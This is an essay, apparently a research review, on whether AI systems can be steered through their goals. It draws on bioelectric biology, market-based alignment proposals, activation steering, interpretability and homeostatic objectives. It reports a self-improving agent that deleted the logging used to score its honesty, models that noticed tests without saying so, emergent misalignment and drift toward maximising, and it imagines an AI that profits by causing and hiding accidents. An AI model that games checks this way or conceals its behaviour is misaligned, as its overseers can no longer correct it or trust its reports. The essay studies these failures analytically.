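*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) builds on a later version of the idea. It cites Pezzulo and Levin's 2015 article instead of the 2016 one, and relies mainly on the cognitive light cone, a concept Levin introduced in 2019. An agent's cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium acts on the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the next century. The cone measures the reach of an agent's goals, not of its senses. For example, someone may see and feel a tumour but be unable to do anything about it.

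On this account, healthy cells pursue large goals because electrical connections give them access to the setpoints of a whole tissue. When cancer-causing genes or lasting stress cut a cell off, it returns to the goals of its single-celled ancestors, such as feeding, moving and multiplying, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Lyons and colleagues say that cancer cells are not more selfish than normal ones but "just have smaller selves".

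Lyons and colleagues cite experiments, some of them in frogs, in which changing cells' voltages prevented or reversed tumours. The results support a role for electrical signals in cancer, but they don't show that a cell's goals have shrunk, because losing a signal that limits growth would have the same effect. Lyons and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that cancer cells communicate and cooperate, which complicates the idea that they act alone.

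They then compare cancer to an externality in economics, a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it, and argue that standard economics cannot define the term rigorously. Suppose Alice's noisy parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to her and cost him $10, he will put up with the noise, and economic theory treats that as his choice. By the same reasoning, Bob also "chooses" the orbit of Mars, so the theory cannot separate the costs he agreed to from those he did not.

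They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. Carbon monoxide is an externality for a household that can't detect it, until the household installs a detector. Similarly, a storm stops being an externality for a person who buys insurance.

This definition covers people who can't respond to what happens to them, but it leaves out who caused the harm. A meteorite that destroys an uninsured house would be an externality, although nobody is misaligned. If a factory poisons a river and the people downstream can manage the danger with expensive filters, the pollution may no longer be an externality. The sizes of different cones are also hard to compare. Pezzulo and Levin note in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* that a cone has many dimensions, and that a honeybee may navigate over long distances while planning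 only a short time ahead.

The comparison with cancer could also mislead people about AI because cancer cells do damage while pursuing small goals, but an AI with an enormous goal could do far more damage. For example, a plan to cover a continent with data centres would have a large cognitive light cone and might leave no room for the people who live there. Lyons and colleagues do recognise that superior intelligences could form plans beyond what humans can predict or regulate. They propose extending what the whole society can detect and control to include the effects of those plans.

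### A market for alignment

Lyons and colleagues want to bring AI systems into the signals that already coordinate people, especially prices. They see alignment as a property of the whole system, and think it pointless to ask whether one agent is aligned in isolation. They also follow the economist Ronald Coase in treating conflicts as reciprocal. If Alice's parties disturb her neighbor Bob, stopping them helps him but harms her. Similarly, people could reduce a conflict with AI by changing the machines or by changing human institutions, whichever has the greater net benefit. The comparison overlooks an important difference, which is that Alice already lives next door, while developers can still decide which AI systems to build.

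Their most concrete proposal is an "alignment compiler", modeled on Levin's hoped-for anatomical compiler, which would translate a desired body shape into the signals that lead cells to build it. Their economic model is a futures market for a country's total spending. Suppose a central bank wants that spending to grow by 5% a year. Traders buy contracts if they expect more growth and sell if they expect less. Each purchase automatically leads the bank to tighten its policy, and each sale leads it to loosen. Trading settles when the market expects 5%. The bank sets the target, and the traders' forecasts determine how it adjusts policy to reach it.

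Lyons and colleagues suggest that similar markets could get AI systems to reveal what people would need to do to align them. An AI that expected a policy to fail could profit by betting against it, so it would have a reason to be honest.

That reason weakens when a trader can cause the event it is betting on. Suppose a $5 contract pays $100 if an AI causes a serious accident this month. An AI that buys 1,000 contracts and then causes an accident makes $95,000. The market also needs a trustworthy measure of the result. No agency publishes a figure for alignment the way statistical agencies do for national spending, and a deceptive AI might hide the accidents that the contracts are about. The proposal could still help with narrow, measurable outcomes that the traders have little power to affect.

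### Whose goals?

A central bank has the authority to choose a 5% target, but it is much less clear who should set a target for AI. Lyons and colleagues call alignment primarily an engineering problem, not a philosophical one about which values are right. Levin's blog post *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, published under the username mlevin77, gives that philosophical question far more weight. He doubts that AI can align with "human values" at all, because people's values differ too much. Some cultures reject even individual freedom and scientific inquiry. Levin says he is not defending moral relativism. He argues that people will have to choose particular values and state them openly, knowing that many others will object.

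The post doesn't cite the 2016 article. Levin's other main claim in the post is that even simple systems have intrinsic motivations that their makers did not put there and cannot yet predict, which is in some tension with a programme of rewriting goals. He cites his laboratory's work on sorting algorithms, short programs that put lists in order, which he says show abilities and goals that nobody wrote into them. In his view, a language model's text could give a false impression of an inner observer while the system contains a quite different mind that nobody has tried to identify.

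Levin explains this with the controversial idea that minds enter the physical world from a "latent space" instead of being created by their makers. The practical warning doesn't depend on that idea, since programs often surprise their programmers. But surprising behavior isn't enough to show that a sorting program has an extra goal. Someone would have to disturb its progress towards that goal and see whether it compensates.

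In *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute, Levin is more hopeful about predicting and reprogramming motivations. The two positions are partly compatible, because an experimenter may fail to foresee a goal when building a system, then find it by testing and change it. But other goals may remain and weaken the effect of the change. If two equally strong thermostats control the heating and cooling of a house, turning one down by 2 degrees cools the house by only about 1. Someone who didn't know about the other thermostat would conclude that the dial was faulty. According to *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin's laboratory is studying how a system's intrinsic motivations relate to the goals its designers tried to build in.

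The computer engineer Ali Minai also takes living things as the model for AI, but is more pessimistic about control. His *Bounded Alignment* (2025) cites one paper that Levin co-authored but not the 2016 article, so the only connection is a similar idea. Minai argues that people cannot have near-total control over artificial general intelligence "even in principle". A robot waiter, for instance, needs autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning, because nobody can plan for everything that happens in a restaurant. The same abilities would let it deceive or disobey, and continued learning could erase the good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

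Goal-level steering depends on a system's ability to choose its own means and sub-goals. This ability worries Minai because the system can choose harmful ones. His argument doesn't quite establish the impossibility he claims, since an agent may be able to deceive people and still reliably not do it. But it explains why setting the right goal would not be enough on its own.

Minai would settle for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He expects no more from AI than from well-behaved people and trained animals. That standard is less comforting at scale, because a million agents that each make 100 decisions a day would still make 10,000 unacceptable decisions daily if 99.99% of those decisions were acceptable.

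To reach even this standard, Minai proposes teaching values in stages from the start of training, much as children learn to control tantrums before they face harder choices. He criticises the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards. He wants the values to be so deep that the agent would find breaking them intolerable. Such values would be almost the opposite of a setpoint that people can rewrite. Their depth would protect good values from tampering, but it would also make any that the developers had chosen badly much harder to correct.

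## Can today's AI systems be steered through their goals?

Steering an AI system the way Pezzulo and Levin propose to steer bodies would require four conditions. The system would need to store a goal, people would need to be able to read that goal and write a new one, and the system would need to pursue the new goal and correct deviations from it. Language-model research from 2025 and 2026 bears on all four, although none of it was designed to test Pezzulo and Levin's proposal.

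### Where a goal could be stored

A language model turns its prompt into lists of numbers called activations. Its layers revise these numbers in turn, and the model then predicts the next piece of text. Training sets another group of numbers, the weights, which determine how each layer revises the activations. A goal could therefore be in the prompt, the activations or the weights.

The prompt is the clearest example of a goal that people can change to steer an AI system. If a user asks for a soup recipe, the request stays in the text that the model works from, and anyone can read it. Replacing "soup" with "bread" changes the whole answer without altering the model's weights.

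But a model's goals aren't all in the prompt. A model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons will usually refuse them whatever the prompt says. Something in the weights works against the instruction, and nobody can read it the way they can read the prompt.

### Three ways to write a goal

Writing an instruction is the simplest method. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs:

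new activation = old activation + α·v,

where v is the vector and α is the strength. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found vectors for traits such as malice and flattery by comparing a model's average activations when it showed a trait and when it didn't. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) when the model played a cruel character and (1, 1) when it played a kind one. The vector for cruelty would be (2, 0). Adding half of it to a neutral activation of (2, 1) gives (3, 1), the cruel average.

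Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) attributes this to steering in the usual place, the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds to. This stream also carries knowledge, ideas of space and time, and much else unrelated to the persona. In the two models studied, the direction for a malicious persona changed sharply at one layer and then stayed constant, which suggests a more precise place to intervene.

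Prompting still beat the other steering methods in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency, and a zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. This seems the right way to score, because a steering vector that forces the concept in but ruins the answer gets no credit. Prompting averaged about 0.9, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into more recognisable pieces, scored below 0.2.

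Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes a model's weights and can affect its behavior well beyond what those examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The broad change did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind it.

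This is the closest of the three methods to the two-headed worms, because a small intervention changed behaviour in many situations and the change lasted after the intervention ended. Activation steering is more like the stove, since its direct effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning may also share the main limitation of the worm example, which is that octanol selected a head the worm could already build. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models with emergent misalignment and other implanted behaviours, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in earlier training. The new data may therefore have selected a character that the model could already play.

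Fine-tuning can also hide what a model has learned without removing it. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and most of the methods appeared to leave the knowledge in place. These experiments were about facts, not goals, but a developer who tries to train away a bad goal has the same problem, because a model that no longer shows the goal might still have it.

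### Does a model return to its task?

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because a system can follow an instruction without correcting deviations from it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, came close to testing this directly. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards an unrelated topic throughout the answer. For each topic, they set the steering strength so that another model scored first attempts at about 30 out of 100 on average.

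In one case, the steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, toward the topic of body positions. It began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The steering continued throughout, but the second attempt scored 75, despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. The smaller models managed them in fewer than 1% of trials. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

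| Condition during steering | Answers that started again | Answers that started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Question plus an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Question only, with 26 internal features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |

McKenzie and colleagues chose the 26 features because their activity differed between answers that matched the question and answers that didn't. Switching off random features of similar strength did not reduce recoveries, so the chosen features probably contribute to recovery. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The count includes only recoveries stated explicitly in the output, so it would leave out any answer that returned to the question without such a statement.

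The team also tested what triggers a restart by giving the off-topic openings that steering had produced to the same model with steering off. The model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections worked. In the matching steered runs, it corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections worked. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model detecting the steering inside itself.

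McKenzie and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about internal monitoring, but it doesn't rule out calling the process feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room, not the state of its own wiring. The model's earlier words can be compared to the room temperature, the question in the prompt to the setpoint, and the steering to a cold front.

A restart also helps the model stay on the subject. In 447 recovered answers, the text after the restart scored 54.5 on a separate scale, compared with 8.7 for steered text with no on-topic opening. When McKenzie and colleagues supplied an on-topic opening of the same length, written without steering, the steered continuation scored 30.4, so about half of the improvement comes from having relevant words to continue from. They could not say whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

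The model's ability to correct itself is limited. It recovered most often under moderate steering, and stronger steering made it just repeat itself. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to succeed.

Such correction could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo a vector that developers had added to make the model more honest. To give the model a new goal, developers have to put it where the correction gets its target, which in these experiments was the prompt.

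*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a quicker kind of correction, from one layer to the next. On its account, natural activations lie in separate basins, and later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back into one. When the researchers followed small spheres of activations through layers 16 to 20, the space around a pair of natural activations formed two lobes. Steering would then work by pushing the activation into another basin, for example from refusing a request to answering it, much like flipping the two-state switch in the worms. The basins could explain why models tolerate small disturbances. But a model that reliably returns to refusing, like the marble returning to the bottom of its bowl, hasn't necessarily stored a goal that refusing serves.

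### Reading a goal from the whole or from the parts

People can read a goal stated in a prompt, but they need tools to find one in the weights or activations. Researchers disagree about which level to study, much as molecular biologists disagree with Pezzulo and Levin.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, built up from its components. The team now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

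One tool that suits this approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must carry. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

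The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence in a description is true. A belief about being tested is also not a goal. A benchmark in which automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model is more relevant. Auditors with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that made the model misaligned.

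Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues for working from the parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many researchers had thought that single neurons mix unrelated concepts too thoroughly to be studied directly. When a neuron does seem to respond to unrelated things, its history often explains the connection. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

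Other researchers have found supporting evidence. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

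Even if neurons are clean, their number is still a difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An engineer who understood each of these neurons would still have to work out what they achieve together. Pezzulo and Levin made the same complaint about lists of molecules.

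Results with individual neurons weaken the idea that control has to come from a higher level. Shone and Dunlap steered models with the outputs of individual neurons about as well as with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Similarly, a biologist can give a worm two heads by reducing the activity of one gene. In practice, the most useful description is the one that lets someone predict the effect of a change. Researchers can currently make such predictions for certain traits and behaviours, but not for a model's goals as a whole.

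### Targets instead of maxima

Developers could also design goals that resemble setpoints from the start. Much writing on AI safety imagines an agent that maximises some quantity without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, consider such maximisation problematic for many reasons. Pihlakas's alternative borrows from homeostasis. The agent has several variables to look after, each with a target, and both too little and too much count against it. A simple version of the loss, which the agent tries to make small, is

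loss = (x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + …,

where each x is a measured value and each r is its setpoint.

Suppose an agent stocks a small shop, with targets of 10 loaves and 10 cartons of milk, and its loss is the sum of the squared differences from those targets. With 4 loaves and 8 cartons, the loss is 36 + 4 = 40. Another loaf would lower it by 11 and another carton by only 3, so the agent buys bread first. If it can afford four items, the best purchase is four loaves, which leaves 8 of each and a loss of 8. Once it has 10 of each, the loss is zero, and an eleventh loaf would raise it to 1. An agent that maximised the total number of items would prefer 30 loaves and no milk to 10 of each, although that choice has a squared loss of 500.

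Squaring makes the largest shortfall the most urgent, and the agent can stop when it reaches its targets. The choice of units also matters. If the agent measured milk in half-cartons instead of cartons, every milk error would count four times as much, so someone has to decide how to weigh the targets against one another.

A setpoint doesn't limit effort either. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to have 9 loaves or 11, its expected number is 10, but its expected loss is still 1. It can lower that loss by counting again, then installing cameras, then locking out the customers. The usual reply is to add targets for effort and side effects, so that extreme precautions add more loss than they remove. A capable agent might then build a helper without those targets, unless the targets also covered what its helpers do.

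In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to such goals over long, simple tasks, such as holding one or several variables near their targets or using a renewable resource without exhausting it. The models often did well at first. Later they could drift into ignoring the targets and pushing one quantity ever higher, like the maximisers in the older warnings, even though they appeared to understand the task. These results give little support to the fourth condition. The models drifted without any outside disturbance, whereas McKenzie and colleagues saw a model return to its task after one.

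### Where the comparison with bodies fails

Unlike a unit in a neural network, a cell has to keep itself alive. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, builds a broader argument on this kind of difference and cites later work by Levin on bioelectric memory. He argues that living things act because their structure channels the constant variability inside them. A digital computer suppresses such variability so that its code runs exactly, and he concludes that what it simulates lacks motivation of its own. Kiefer thinks this lack predicts reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for registering no mess might avoid looking at messy rooms.

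A thermostat can be steered by changing its set point even though it isn't alive. Steering through goals requires a system that reduces the difference between a target and a measurement, but the system doesn't have to care about the result. Kiefer may be right about motivation, but reward hacking isn't good evidence for that view, because living things also satisfy a signal without getting what it stood for. People do this when they drink diet cola, which tastes sweet but contains no sugar. Units with no interests of their own can't break away from the whole as cancer cells do. They also can't adapt individually as the newt's kidney cells did, so any flexibility has to come from the network as a whole.

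Training may also give an AI system a different goal from the one intended. If an assistant learns only from conversations in which the user is right, "tell the truth" and "agree with the user" earn the same reward, and they lead to different behaviour only when a user is wrong. Biologists face a similar problem, since nobody could tell the altered worms from ordinary ones until the next cut. They can keep cutting worms, and AI developers can keep testing models in new situations. But a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, which a worm doesn't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Tools that read activations are therefore more important for AI than voltage dyes are for worms.

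Even when an AI system is given the right goal, it can still choose how to pursue it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues described a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. They asked it to reduce false claims about tool use, such as reporting that it had run a test when it hadn't. One version got the full score of 2.0 by removing the logging that the scoring system used to detect such claims.

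A setpoint would not have prevented this. If the target were zero detected false claims, deleting the log would bring the squared error to zero just as honest behaviour would. Developers can prevent the agent from altering the measurements and add targets for how it pursues its goal. Those measures would have blocked this shortcut, but developers would still have to anticipate other shortcuts before the agent found them.
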